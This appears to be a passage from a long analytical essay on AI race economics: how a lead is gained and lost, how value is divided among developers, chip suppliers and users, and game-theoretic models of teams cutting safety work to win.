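In one of Sytsma's examples, both gaps close at a rate of 0.25 a year and the two effects are 0.05 and 0.1. The product of the effects (0.005) is smaller than the product of the closing rates (0.0625), so the economies converge. In another example, both gaps close at a rate of 0.2 and both effects are 0.9. The product of the effects (0.81) is now larger than the product of the closing rates (0.04), so the leader pulls away, even though its AI does not improve itself.

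When chips are scarce, the leader can't use its AI as widely as it would like, but the shortage doesn't always help the follower. The leader still pulls away if

(effect of use on quality) × (reinvestment in hardware) > (closing rate of the quality gap) × (closing rate of the hardware gap − reinvestment in hardware)

In the second example, the hardware gap also closes at 0.2 and reinvestment is 0.1, so the left side is 0.09 and the right side is 0.02. The richer economy buys chips too fast for the poorer one to catch up. If AI improves itself strongly enough for the quality gap to widen on its own, the leader's advantage grows whether or not chips are scarce.

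Nobody knows the true values of these rates, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran 4,000 simulations of twenty years each. The leader started 3, 6, 12 or 24 months ahead, and investment responded either quickly or slowly to differences in productivity.

| Head start | Gap closes, fast investment | Gap closes, slow investment | Income gap reaches 100-fold, fast investment | Income gap reaches 100-fold, slow investment |
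|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 23.6% | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 22.2% | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 20.0% | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 20.2% | 62.0% | 58.4% |

The length of the head start mostly affects how far apart the economies are after twenty years, and hardly affects whether the gap closes. In the runs that diverged without reaching a hundredfold gap, the leader was on average about 30% richer by then, which few people would call decisive.

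These shares depend on the ranges chosen for the model's parameters, so they shouldn't be read as the chances of each outcome in the real world. The parameter for how a quality gap changes by itself ranged from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five eighths of the runs assumed that the gap widens by itself. Those runs account for 1,942 of the 2,024 in which the income gap reached a hundredfold. Even in the other runs, the ranges favoured divergence when chips were plentiful. The two effects each ranged from 0 to 1, so their product averaged 0.25, while the product of the two closing rates could not exceed about 0.11. Sytsma calls some of the ranges speculative and says the results aren't forecasts.

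Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. A denial policy restricted the leader's chips and slowed its research. At medium strength, it prevented a hundredfold gap in 6% of the cases with self-improving AI and 68% of those without. At full strength, it prevented the gap in 12% and 93%. Even at full strength, a milder policy that mainly limited where the leader could deploy its AI prevented the gap in fewer than 1% of the cases with self-improving AI and about 19% of those without. The figures for cases without self-improvement come from only about 80 runs.

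Strong denial worked in about a quarter of the cases with self-improving AI when the follower acted early. Sytsma concludes that timing matters more than force, but the results support this better for self-improving AI than for the other cases, where strong denial did about as well when it started somewhat later.

The model assumes that AI can replace people in every job and that it reliably does what its operators want. The closing rates stay the same for twenty years, so the follower never tries harder or copies more as it falls behind. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, the gap would eventually stop growing, though it could still be very large. The model also leaves out alliances and most trade between the two economies.

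### From economies to companies

The same kinds of feedback can operate inside an AI company, since its models help with research, their use provides experience, and revenue pays for chips. But a follower company has more ways to catch up than a follower economy. It can raise money from investors before it has any income, buy chips from the leader's supplier, and hire the leader's engineers, all of which would make gaps close faster than they do between rival countries.

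A company also has weaker means of holding others back than a government does. It can't impose export controls, although it may lobby for rules that are harder for smaller competitors to meet. A hundredfold advantage would also mean less for a company than for a country, because a company with a hundred times its rival's revenue dominates a market but still has to pay taxes and obey the law.

The results that carry over best are two conditions to watch for. If the leader's own AI speeds up its research faster than its discoveries reach competitors, even a short lead can grow. If revenue gives the leader access to chips that others can't get, its lead can last even without self-improving AI. Sytsma's percentages don't apply to companies.

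### Turnover at the top

So far, the lead in AI has changed hands often. Epoch AI's analysis, announced in *The Epoch Brief* in July 2026, found that GPT-4 had the highest score on its capabilities index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top position has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and that the median stay was about seven weeks. That is less than half the shortest lead that Kokotajlo thought might be decisive.

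These figures describe individual models, and a company can replace its own leading model with a newer one. According to scores listed by Epoch AI, Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the lead in November 2025 and kept it for about three weeks. OpenAI then held the top score until at least the middle of June 2026, with four successive models from GPT-5.2 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro. The same company therefore led for six months, although the top model changed three times during that period.

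Six months is still a short time, and the margin was often tiny. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, scored 161.0, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3. The uncertainty in each score was several points, and customers could have chosen either model.

The ranking also leaves out most of what companies keep private, so a laboratory with a much better internal model would appear only as far ahead as its last release. Anthropic's unreleased models and redacted evidence are a small example of the move toward secrecy that Kokotajlo described in 2019.

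### Open-weight models

Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an *open-weight* model. The lag between the leading models and the best open-weight ones shows how long it takes for an ability that one company sells to become nearly free. Epoch AI first put the average lag at three months, or about 7 points on its index. It later found an average of four months since January 2026, or 8 points, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

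The lag is longer on some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model at cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of the leading closed models from six to seven months earlier. It also reports that in September open-weight models were about seven months behind on a test that uses photographs of furniture assembly. These tests are much narrower than the general index, so the longer lags don't show that open-weight models have started to fall further behind overall.

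A lag of only a few months can also hide a considerable difference in quality. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. In June, GLM-5.2 scored 51, which matched a GPT-5.4 model released only 3.4 months earlier and was close to the score of the spring's best model. But Claude Fable 5, which was already on sale, had scored 60.

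Because of these lags, a developer can charge a premium for its best system only while that system is new. If a free model will be as good in four to seven months, customers who don't need the newest abilities can wait for it.

### Theft, departures and imitation

Competitors catch up partly by learning what the leader knows. Engineers who change jobs bring what their old employer had discovered by the time they left. Rivals can also study the leader's product or train their own models on its answers. A thief who copies the model gets all its capabilities at once, but still needs enough chips to run it and the skill to improve it.

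Most of these routes take time, and the delay limits how long a lead can be. If rivals learn each of the leader's discoveries and put it to use after six months, the leader can never be much more than six months ahead, however many discoveries it makes. At the recent pace of about 15 points a year on Epoch AI's index, that delay would keep rivals within 7 or 8 points of the leader. In a fast takeoff, the same delay could leave them far behind. On Gan's path, a rival six months behind would be only 29% of the way when the leader finished.

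It therefore matters whether leaks speed up along with research. A reader commenting on the *Review* argued that they may not, because leaking and spying depend on people and institutions, which change more slowly than technology. Kokotajlo agreed that this makes a decisive advantage more likely than in earlier periods of rapid change, but he wasn't sure it would outweigh the automatic shrinking of leads.

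AI could also help a rival benefit from theft sooner. The rival might use a stolen model to explain the model's design or help improve it, and so would no longer need months to train its staff. The leader's security would then matter more than its head start, because a single theft, even a late one, could remove the whole lead.

### When AI does the research

The record since 2024 comes from a period when people did most of the research and much knowledge was public. If AI takes over the research, a larger share of a company's discoveries may come from systems that only it has, so its lead in months could shrink less or not at all. Selling those systems would speed up its rivals too, which is one reason to keep them in-house.

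The value of a lead at that point depends on the returns parameter r, which determines whether each doubling of software performance takes less time than the one before. Suppose two companies have the same fixed number of chips, the first doubling takes a month, and one company automates its research three months before the other. By the time the follower automates its own, the leader's software is 64 times as good if r is 2, but only about five times as good if r is 0.7.

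The difference grows later on. If r is 0.7, a company three months ahead during the tenth doubling has software only about 16% better than its rival's. If r is 2, that doubling takes a little over a day, so a three-month lead is enormous. The follower would still reach the same result only three months later, and it would start to close the gap once the leader's software got as good as its chips allowed. Being first would then give a lasting advantage only if the leader had used those months to gain something its rival couldn't get from better software alone, such as most of the available chips, long contracts with customers or the support of a government.

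## How the value is divided among finisher, forerunners, suppliers and users

A company that uses a short lead to get chips, contracts or political support is doing what successful innovators have usually had to do. A better invention is seldom enough to succeed, and most of the value of new technology goes to people who didn't invent it.

### What innovators usually keep

The best-known estimate of the innovators' share comes from the economist William Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*. Using data on American business from 1948 to 2001, he estimated how much profits above a normal return on capital rose when productivity improved. He found that lower costs mostly led to lower prices rather than higher profits, and concluded that innovators kept about 2.2% of the value of their innovations.

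He arrived at this figure from two others. Innovators at first kept about 7% of the yearly benefit, and this extra profit then shrank by about 20% a year as competitors caught up. If the benefit itself continues indefinitely at the same level, then

Share kept = initial share × discount rate / (discount rate + yearly rate of erosion)

The discount rate is how much less a dollar counts for each year it is delayed. At about 9%, the formula gives 7% × 0.09 / 0.29, or 2.2%.

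Profits on a given AI system probably erode much faster than 20% a year, since open-weight models have recently trailed the leaders by only about four months. If the extra profit halved every four months, the developer would keep about 0.3% of the value.

Even a small share of the value of transformative AI could be enormous. If AI did work worth $50 trillion a year, roughly what the world now spends on human labour, a 7% share would be $3.5 trillion in the first year. Nordhaus's figure is also an average over a whole economy, so it is a poor guide to how well one exceptional company could do.

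### Complementary assets

In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revision of a 1986 paper, Teece tries to explain why some innovators do far better than others. For example, the British company EMI developed the CAT scanner, the greatest advance in radiology since the discovery of X-rays, and began selling it in the United States in 1973. EMI lost the lead within six years and had left the business by the eighth year. IBM succeeded with its personal computer even though neither the parts nor the design was advanced, and had shipped more than 500,000 of them by the end of 1984.

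To make money from an invention, a firm also needs what Teece calls *complementary assets*, such as manufacturing, marketing and after-sales support. If a strong patent or a well-kept secret prevents copying, the inventor has time to build or buy the assets it lacks. If copying is easy, success depends on access to them. Owners of specialised, scarce assets have much more power than owners of generic ones, such as most of the equipment for making running shoes, who have little power because many firms have the same assets.

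Suppose a model and a data centre can earn 100 together and nothing apart. How their owners split the 100 depends on how many competitors each owner has, not on which of the two was harder to create. If three developers have equally good models and only one data centre is available, the developers will bid against each other until its owner gets nearly all of the 100. If only one developer has a model and three data centres are available, the developer gets nearly all of it.

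AI developers are somewhere between these extremes. Patents rarely protect software well, but a company can keep its trained models secret. Chips, data centres, electricity and customers' private records are harder for a newcomer to obtain than a published method.

The problem is worse for technologies with many uses. Teece (2018), in *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy*, writes that their pioneers "can typically extract only a tiny fraction of the value". He includes AI among these technologies and thinks it might eventually rank with steam and electricity. The laser had no obvious application when researchers invented it around 1960. Lasers are now used in supermarket checkouts, hospitals and telephone networks, but the inventors could hardly have charged for uses that nobody had thought of. Intel is one exception. It invented the microprocessor and still had a leading position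 more than 30 years later.

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) predicts that AI developers will fare like the railway companies, which built expensive infrastructure whose price then fell while their customers prospered. Andrew Carnegie, for example, made his fortune in steel using a supply chain that the railways had made possible. But a sufficiently capable AI might be able to do its customers' work, which a railway could not.

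### Paying for the early steps

Forerunners are usually in a weaker position than suppliers because a research team can't withdraw a published idea the way a chip maker can stop deliveries. Scotchmer (1991), in *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*, criticised economists for studying inventions in isolation and overlooking how much early innovators give to later ones.

In *Intellectual Property*, Gallini and Scotchmer (2002) describe the first and second innovators as dividing a single pot of money, so whatever goes to one reduces the other's reason to invest. The problem is greatest for a research tool whose entire value lies in the later inventions it makes possible. The early steps toward a final insight resemble such a tool.

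Suppose team 1's step costs 30 and earns nothing by itself. Team 2's step costs 60 and completes a product that earns 100. Together the two steps cost 90, so the product is worth developing, but the teams may still fail to develop it.

| Arrangement | Paid to team 1 | Team 1's profit | Team 2's profit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team 1 has no rights over the product | 0 | −30 | 40 | Team 1 never starts |
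| Team 1 can block the product, and they agree a licence after team 2 finishes | 50 | 20 | −10 | Team 2 never starts |
| Team 1 can block the product, and they agree a licence before team 2 starts | 20 | −10 | 20 | Team 1 never starts |
| The same, but the product earns 130 | 35 | 5 | 35 | Both go ahead |

If the teams negotiate after team 2 has spent its 60, they divide the full 100. With equal bargaining power, each gets 50, so team 2 loses 10. If they negotiate beforehand, team 2 can walk away and save its 60, so they divide only the 40 left after that cost. Team 1's share is then 20, which doesn't cover the 30 it has already spent.

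Gallini and Scotchmer report Jerry Green and Scotchmer's general conclusion from 1995 that patents have to last longer when different firms take the steps than when one firm takes them all. In the example, a single firm would go ahead if the product earned more than 90, but separate teams need it to earn more than 120. A longer patent is one way to increase its earnings.

Strong rights for earlier teams cause more problems as more teams build on each other's work. If nine earlier teams each demanded 12% of the revenue, the tenth would owe 108%. Even a single owner can hold up progress. James Watt refused to license his steam engine patents to people who wanted to improve on them, and many delayed inventions followed when the patents expired in 1800.

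### Published research and the reasons to stop

AI research has mostly followed the pattern in the first row of the table. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, a study of the market for AI models, Korinek and Vipra (2024) note that today's language models are based on the transformer, which researchers at Google Brain developed. Google published the design in 2017, and its rivals built businesses on it without paying for it. The rapid rise of language models then surprised Google.

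The example implies that nobody would have taken these early steps, but the people who did had other income. Universities and governments paid for much of the research, and Google could pay for its share from advertising. Publishing also brought scientists recognition and helped companies recruit them. These rewards may be enough for a paper that took six people a year, but they are unlikely to cover a training run that costs billions of dollars.

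A company might therefore prefer to wait for somebody else to publish. Suppose two companies could each take team 1's step for 30. If one of them pays and publishes, each has an even chance of completing the product and earning the 40 left after the cost of the last step. The company that paid expects to lose 10, and the other expects to gain 20. Each would rather wait, so the step may never happen. If the company that pays can keep its result secret and take the last step alone, it gains 10.

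Secrecy can therefore make an early step worth paying for, but it has drawbacks for everyone else. A rival may spend another 30 to rediscover the same thing, and two teams that each have half of an answer may never learn that they could combine their work.

A company that makes its money elsewhere can still benefit from giving its models away. Korinek and Vipra give two reasons why Meta let anyone download its Llama models. Meta earned its revenue from advertising, which free models didn't undercut. It had also entered the market late with a weaker model, and giving the model away was the only way to gain a significant place there.

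A developer that does sell its model must choose how open to make it. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a developer that licenses a model to a company that adapts it for users. More openness makes the adaptation cheaper, but it can also help a rival's model compete. The company gets better at adapting the model with experience, and if it can use that experience with another developer's model, the first developer finds it harder to keep the customer.

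### Falling prices

So far, competition has passed much of the gain from better AI on to users. When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, GPT-4 had a clear technological lead. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had produced models better than the original GPT-4. When users compared answers, the top model had only a 57.7% chance of beating the fourth-ranked one. OpenAI had cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92% in less than 20 months, and many observers thought the leading companies' prices barely covered the cost of running the models.

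Prices kept falling. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found that open models cost 90% less than closed ones of the same intelligence. They used records from Microsoft's cloud service and from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to many models. In the later journal version, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis estimate that the price of a given level of intelligence fell roughly a thousandfold in total. After a fall that large, a capability that once brought in $1 billion would bring in $1 million from the same amount of use.

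Developers avoid most of this loss by replacing their products with better ones. According to a seminar summary of the research, the average price customers paid, weighted by use, stayed roughly flat while the price of a given level of intelligence fell. Customers evidently moved to better models instead of paying less for the old ones. If a finishing team built a model so capable that customers wanted nothing better, it could not sell them a replacement, and the model's price would fall as the prices of earlier models did.

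Customers switch models more slowly than the price difference might suggest. Demirer and colleagues found that most firms did most of their work with one model, although no single model dominated every use. Closed models handle most of the traffic on OpenRouter, although they cost several times as much as open ones. This slow switching gives developers some power over prices, even when they have close rivals.

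The same study estimated that a 1% price cut raises use by slightly more than 1% in the short run, so total spending hardly changes. If this held for larger cuts, a customer who spent $100 a month would get ten times as much use for the same $100 after a 90% cut. Economists would value the gain at about $230 a month, which is $100 times the natural logarithm of 10. This is less than the $900 that the additional use would have cost at the old price, because the additional uses are worth less to the customer than the first ones. The study's estimate is preliminary. Most of the executives in the survey mentioned earlier had also seen no effect of AI on their firm's productivity, so some of the gain may not have been realized yet.

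### Chip makers and cloud companies

Nvidia, a supplier, has had the largest visible income from the AI boom. Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (August 2026) reports that the company took in $89 billion from data centres in one quarter. At that rate it would take in $356 billion a year, more than two and a half times the roughly $135 billion in annualised revenue that recent reports give for OpenAI and Anthropic together.

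The comparison doesn't show that Nvidia gets two and a half times as much of AI's value. Nvidia also sells to cloud companies and many other AI developers, and revenue isn't profit. Much of the money comes from investors who expect AI to earn more later. If it doesn't, Nvidia will keep money it was paid for value that AI never created.

The cloud companies are taking more of that risk. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports the four companies' planned investment. They can earn rent from data centres whichever developer wins, but only if enough customers pay for AI. Some also own stakes in the developers they supply. Korinek and Vipra put Microsoft's funding of OpenAI at close to $14 billion by late 2024.

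These arrangements could lead to fewer and larger companies. Economic Policy's *AI monopolies*, a summary of Korinek and Vipra's study, warns that AI developers will have growing incentives to combine with suppliers of chips and data, and with companies that sell consumer products. Teece would advise developers to do this, because owning a scarce complementary asset is safer than depending on someone else's.

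High fixed costs tend to have the same effect. Suppose training a competitive model costs $10 billion a year, and customers buy 5 billion tasks a year at $2 more per task than it costs to run them. One developer breaks even, but two that split the market equally each lose $5 billion a year. Either one leaves or prices rise. Current prices may therefore be too low to last, and users may later lose some of their gains to higher prices.

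*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) argues that AI markets can be unstable and concentrated at the same time. A firm loses its value quickly if it stops improving, but feedback between use and quality can also increase a small early advantage until one firm dominates. The leading firm has changed frequently since 2024, which fits the argument for instability better than the argument for concentration.

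### Whether AGI would break the pattern

The history of innovation may be a poor guide to AGI, because earlier inventors couldn't use their inventions to do everyone else's job. Korinek and Vipra point out that if AI could do any cognitive work, and any physical work with the right equipment, the market for it "would be the entire economy".

Many complementary assets consist largely of skilled people. If EMI had owned an AGI, it could have used thousands of copies to sell scanners, train hospital staff and write manuals. A developer with AGI might also stop selling its model and sell the model's work instead. It could then charge slightly less than human firms, take their customers and keep most of the savings.

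This works only while no rival has equally good AI, because two evenly matched developers would undercut each other's prices, whether they sold access to a model or ran law firms. A developer that can enter every market must do so before its rivals catch up, and opening thousands of businesses in three months would be difficult even with excellent staff.

The developer also needs chips and electricity. With enough chips to do 1% of the world's paid work, it could replace about $500 billion of labour a year, or rather more if it picked the best-paid jobs. To do more, it would have to buy or build more capacity. Its AI could design better chips, but somebody would still have to build the factories. A fast takeoff would leave little time for that, so the owners of existing chips would be in a very strong position.

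Competition between developers can benefit suppliers instead of users. If two developers have AGI and there aren't enough chips, each will pay more for chips as long as it can still make a profit on them. The shortage also limits how much work the AI can do, so the price of that work stays high and most of the profit goes to whoever controls the chips. This could change over a longer period if AI-run factories made chips and power plants plentiful.

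With AGI, the finishing team would thus no longer need partners who contribute mainly skill, but it would still need those who own scarce equipment or have legal authority. The first group is much larger than the second, so the team could well keep more than Nordhaus's 2.2%. It would probably keep most of the value only if it also had a long lead and its own supply of chips.

### Taxes and takeover

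The state is the hardest partner for an AI company to replace, because the company's ownership of its model, data centres and money depends on law. A government that doesn't want one company to collect the profits of AGI could tax those profits, regulate the company's prices, make it license the technology to rivals or nationalise it.

Governments have intervened in this way before. In 1917, as the United States entered the First World War, its government pressed the Wright and Curtiss companies to pool their aircraft patents, which manufacturers could then use for a fixed fee per aeroplane. The Wright company kept its business but could no longer decide who built aircraft.

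A tax on profits can take a large part of the finisher's share without changing how it runs its business. If one plan earns 100 and another earns 80, a 50% tax leaves 50 and 40, so the company still prefers the first. But the tax can discourage teams from starting. Suppose ten teams each spend 10 for an equal chance of winning 120. Each expects to receive 12 and so to gain 2. A 50% tax on the winner's profit of 110 leaves it with 65 of the 120. Each team then expects to receive only 6.5 after spending 10, so none enters. The government could avoid this by letting the losing teams recover part of their costs, or by taxing only profits well above what was needed to attract the teams.

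Some developers have promised to share any windfall, but governments can tax a company whether or not it keeps its promise. The government of the finishing team's home country can tax its profits or seize its data centres. Other governments can tax its sales to their citizens or keep the company out, which gives them very little influence unless it needs their markets.

Christiano expects that others would take a dominant firm's assets by force, which is plausible if the government notices in time. During a slow takeoff, officials could anticipate the profits years ahead, but the company could use those years to gain shareholders, employees and voters who would defend it. A fast takeoff gives both the government and the company less time. Korinek and Vipra warn that concentrated control of AGI would bring power well beyond the economy, and a company with that much influence might be able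 to stop the government from taxing it or taking it over.

### The finisher's share in the three cases

The value profile limits what the finisher can charge, because customers who already have useful systems will pay only for the improvement. Suppose the completed technology is worth 100 a year for twenty years, or 2,000 in all, and the earlier systems are available at cost. The finisher can charge 60% of the value the last step adds, half of which it must pay to a chip supplier, until rivals match it and it earns nothing more.

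| Value profile | Users' yearly payment for the last step | Finisher's total if rivals take three months | Finisher's total if rivals take ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final insight (0, 0, 100) | 60 | 7.5 | 300 |
| Late stages (5, 15, 80) | 48 | 6 | 240 |
| Gradual (30, 35, 35) | 21 | 2.6 | 105 |

The finisher earns nearly three times as much in the final insight case as in the gradual case, but forty times as much with a ten-year lead as with a three-month lead. It gets less than 0.4% of the total value from a final insight that rivals copy in three months, and about 5% from the last step of a gradual series if nobody can match it for ten years.

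Once rivals arrive, the division of value depends on whether chips are scarce. In the final insight case with a three-month lead, if chips were plentiful, the price would fall to cost and users would keep more than 99% of the 2,000. If chips stayed scarce, users might keep paying 60 a year, all of which would go to the supplier once the developers bid against each other for chips. The supplier would then collect about 1,190 over the twenty years, and the finisher would collect 7.5.

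In all of these cases, the forerunners get nothing from the last step unless they hold rights over it, but the profile affects what they have when it arrives. Before a final insight, they have had no product to sell and have lived on grants or investors' money. In the gradual case, they already have customers, data centres and experience. If a newcomer takes the last step and its method is easy to copy, they may earn more from it than the newcomer, as EMI's competitors did from the scanner. A finisher that was also a forerunner is much better placed. If it took the last two steps of the gradual series, it could charge for 70 of the 100 instead of 35, as long as nobody had copied the earlier step.

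## How the size of the prize changes the risks teams accept

The more value a team can keep if it finishes, the stronger its reason to hurry, and one way to hurry is to skip safety work. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this choice. The journal *AI & Society* published the paper in 2016, and many later studies of AI races build on it.

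### A race in which safety costs speed

In the model, each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds the AI first. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own project succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. Armstrong and colleagues call e *enmity*. When e = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

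Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a level below s − Δ. It would then win and get slightly less than s − Δ, which is its chance of avoiding disaster. By staying behind, it gets (1 − e) × s. Overtaking isn't worthwhile as long as

s − Δ ≤ (1 − e) × s

which simplifies to s ≤ Δ / e. The leader takes as many precautions as it can without giving the follower a reason to overtake, so

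Leader's safety = capability lead / e, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.2 and e = 0.8, the leader sets its safety at 0.25. To catch up, the follower would have to cut its own safety to 0.05, for an expected payoff of 0.05. It gets the same payoff by losing (0.2 × 0.25), so it gains nothing by catching up. If the leader chose 0.35 instead, the follower could win with a safety level of almost 0.15 but would get only 0.07 by losing, so it would overtake. At e = 0.4, the follower minds losing less, and the leader can raise its safety to 0.5.

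| Chance of disaster | e = 0.2 | e = 0.4 | e = 0.8 | e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of 0.1 | 50% | 75% | 87.5% | 90% |
| Lead of 0.2 | 0% | 50% | 75% | 80% |
| Lead of 0.4 | 0% | 0% | 50% | 60% |

A lead of 1 equals the time a team would save by dropping all its precautions. If that is ten months, a lead of 0.2 is two months, which is longer than most AI models have recently stayed at the top of the rankings.

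The model assumes that each added bit of safety slows a team by the same amount, although some safety work also makes a product better. It also assumes that a team without precautions is certain to cause a disaster. The percentages are therefore not forecasts. The more useful result is that a leader's caution depends on how much its closest rival minds losing.

### What the loser loses

Enmity sounds like hatred, but e can be high between teams that like each other. It compares two gaps:

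e = (payoff from winning − payoff from losing) / (payoff from winning − payoff from disaster)

If every payoff doubles, e stays the same. A larger prize makes the race more dangerous only if it widens the gap between winning and losing by a larger percentage than it widens the gap between winning and disaster.

The *prize share* is the fraction of the developers' total payoff that goes only to the winner. Suppose two developers will earn 120 between them if all goes well, and nothing after a disaster. With a prize share of two thirds, the winner alone gets 80 and the two split the other 40 equally. The winner ends up with 100 and the loser with 20, so e is 0.8. With a prize share of a quarter, the winner gets 75 and the loser 45, and e is 0.4.

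The risks developers accept also depend on what they already have. In the earlier example of a final insight, finishing first was worth 7.5 if rivals caught up in three months and 300 if they took ten years. Suppose each developer also has a business worth 100 that it would keep after losing the race but lose in a disaster. With the small prize, e is 7.5 / 107.5, or about 0.07, and a leader that is 0.2 ahead can be completely safe. With the large prize, e is 300 / 400, or 0.75, and the same leader's safety falls to 0.27.

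A gradual value profile therefore makes teams less willing to take risks, because they already have products and customers to protect before the last step. If earlier steps have earned nothing and losers get nothing, e is 1 no matter how small the prize is.

The kind of disaster matters even more. Suppose a developer values winning at 100, losing at 0 and the death of everyone, itself included, at −900. Then e is only 0.1, and a lead of 0.1 is enough for complete safety. Money alone can hardly make such a developer reckless. It would knowingly take large risks only if it thought a rival's victory was almost as bad as its own death, perhaps because it expected the rival to rule the world. A developer that doesn't believe in the danger could take the same risks without fearing a rival's victory.

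### More teams and more information

With more teams, the two most capable are usually closer together, so the leader has less room for caution. In the model, each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and some maximum. If the maximum is 1, the average lead is a third with two teams and a sixth with five.

Armstrong and colleagues also compare what teams know about each other. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when the maximum capability is 1.

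| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.4 | 0% | 52% | 35% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.8 | 38% | 63% | 59% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.4 | 50% | 68% | 60% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.8 | 75% | 80% | 79% |

The race is safest when teams don't know where they stand, because cutting corners then has only a modest chance of changing the result. A team that knows its rival is just behind can be almost sure that cutting corners will affect the result. When each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', the weak teams are the ones that take risks. In that case, additional teams can make the race safer if capability matters much more than risk-taking, because the teams are unlikely to all be weak. With a maximum capability of 8 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from about 1.2% with two teams to 0.1%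 with five.

Later work supports the worry about the number of teams. Gan cites a 2026 study by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which fragmentation shifts the industry's resources toward speed. Gan's model has an explicit takeoff period and covers the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The finding about information is more disputed. Gan also cites Fudenberg and Koh (2026), who find that hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to hold back. Secrecy may stop a follower from seeing that it could overtake the leader, but it also stops rivals from checking that the leader is keeping an agreement.

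### Deploying at an expected loss

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the teams choose how careful to be. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, asks instead when a developer will deploy an AGI that may not be safe. Tan first posted the study in December 2025. Two players each want to deploy first, and waiting allows more safety research, which raises the probability π that the AGI is safe. The payoffs are

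First player's payoff = (1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

Second player's payoff = S × π × V − (1 − π) × D

V is the value of a safe AGI, S is the second player's share of it, D is what each player loses in a disaster, and I is the cost of deploying. The expected loss from a disaster, (1 − π) × D, is the same in both lines, because waiting doesn't protect a player from its rival's mistake.

Suppose V = 100, S = 0.1, π = 0.6, D = 200 and I = 10. The player who deploys first expects 54 − 80 − 10 = −36, and the other expects 6 − 80 = −74. Both would prefer that nobody deploy, but if one of them is going to, each would rather go first. If D doubles to 400, the payoffs fall to −116 and −154. The advantage of going first is still 38, so a worse disaster doesn't make either player more willing to wait.

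Going first beats going second when V is above I / [(1 − 2S) × π], which is about 21 here. Deploying has a positive expected value only when V is above [I + (1 − π) × D] / [(1 − S) × π], or about 167. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the *suicide region*. When D is 400, this region extends from 21 to 315.

Concern about safety can make the race worse. If a developer thinks its own AGI has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 50% chance, going first seems to reduce its expected loss by 10% of D, or 20 in the example. A greater fear of disaster therefore gives it a stronger reason to go first. Tan finds this reasoning in statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Two rivals can each believe they are the more careful one, even though at least one of them must be wrong.

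Tan's result depends heavily on the assumption that the rival will deploy if the first player doesn't. If instead the rival deploys with probability q, and both get 0 if neither deploys, waiting is worth −74 × q. Deploying, which is worth −36, is then better only if q is above 49%. With D at 400, q has to be above 75%, so a larger disaster does deter deployment once the rival might hold back. Tan acknowledges an earlier RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint is stable if the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first. Fudenberg and Koh likewise find that a high enough risk rules out perpetual racing.

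Tan's model is therefore best read as describing two players who no longer expect each other to hold back. A frightening but survivable accident would do little by itself to change their decisions, but a larger share for the loser could change them a lot. In the example, each player would prefer to wait if the loser's share were above about 42%. Closing the suicide region at every value of V would require a share of 47%, which is nearly an equal split. Raising the share from 10% to only 30% moves the region from 21–167 to 42–214, so players wait for a more valuable AGI but still deploy at an expected loss.

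### People and language models in a race game

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied how people behave in a race game played online in pairs, which 340 people completed. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also had a higher immediate payoff, at 2.4 against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe.

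The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, so it took nine rounds on average. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100, and tied players split it. The winner could lose everything, with a probability equal to the fraction of rounds in which it had played Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%. The loser did not face this risk and kept its round payments.

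The prize makes a little risk attractive even at the highest cap. If both players choose Safe for nine rounds, each gets 9 plus half the prize of 100, or 59. A player who chooses Unsafe once while the other stays Safe wins the whole prize but has a 10% chance of losing everything, for an expected payoff of about 99. If the loser were guaranteed 40 of the 100, the same choice would yield only about 63. The experiment didn't test this, because the prize was the same in every race.

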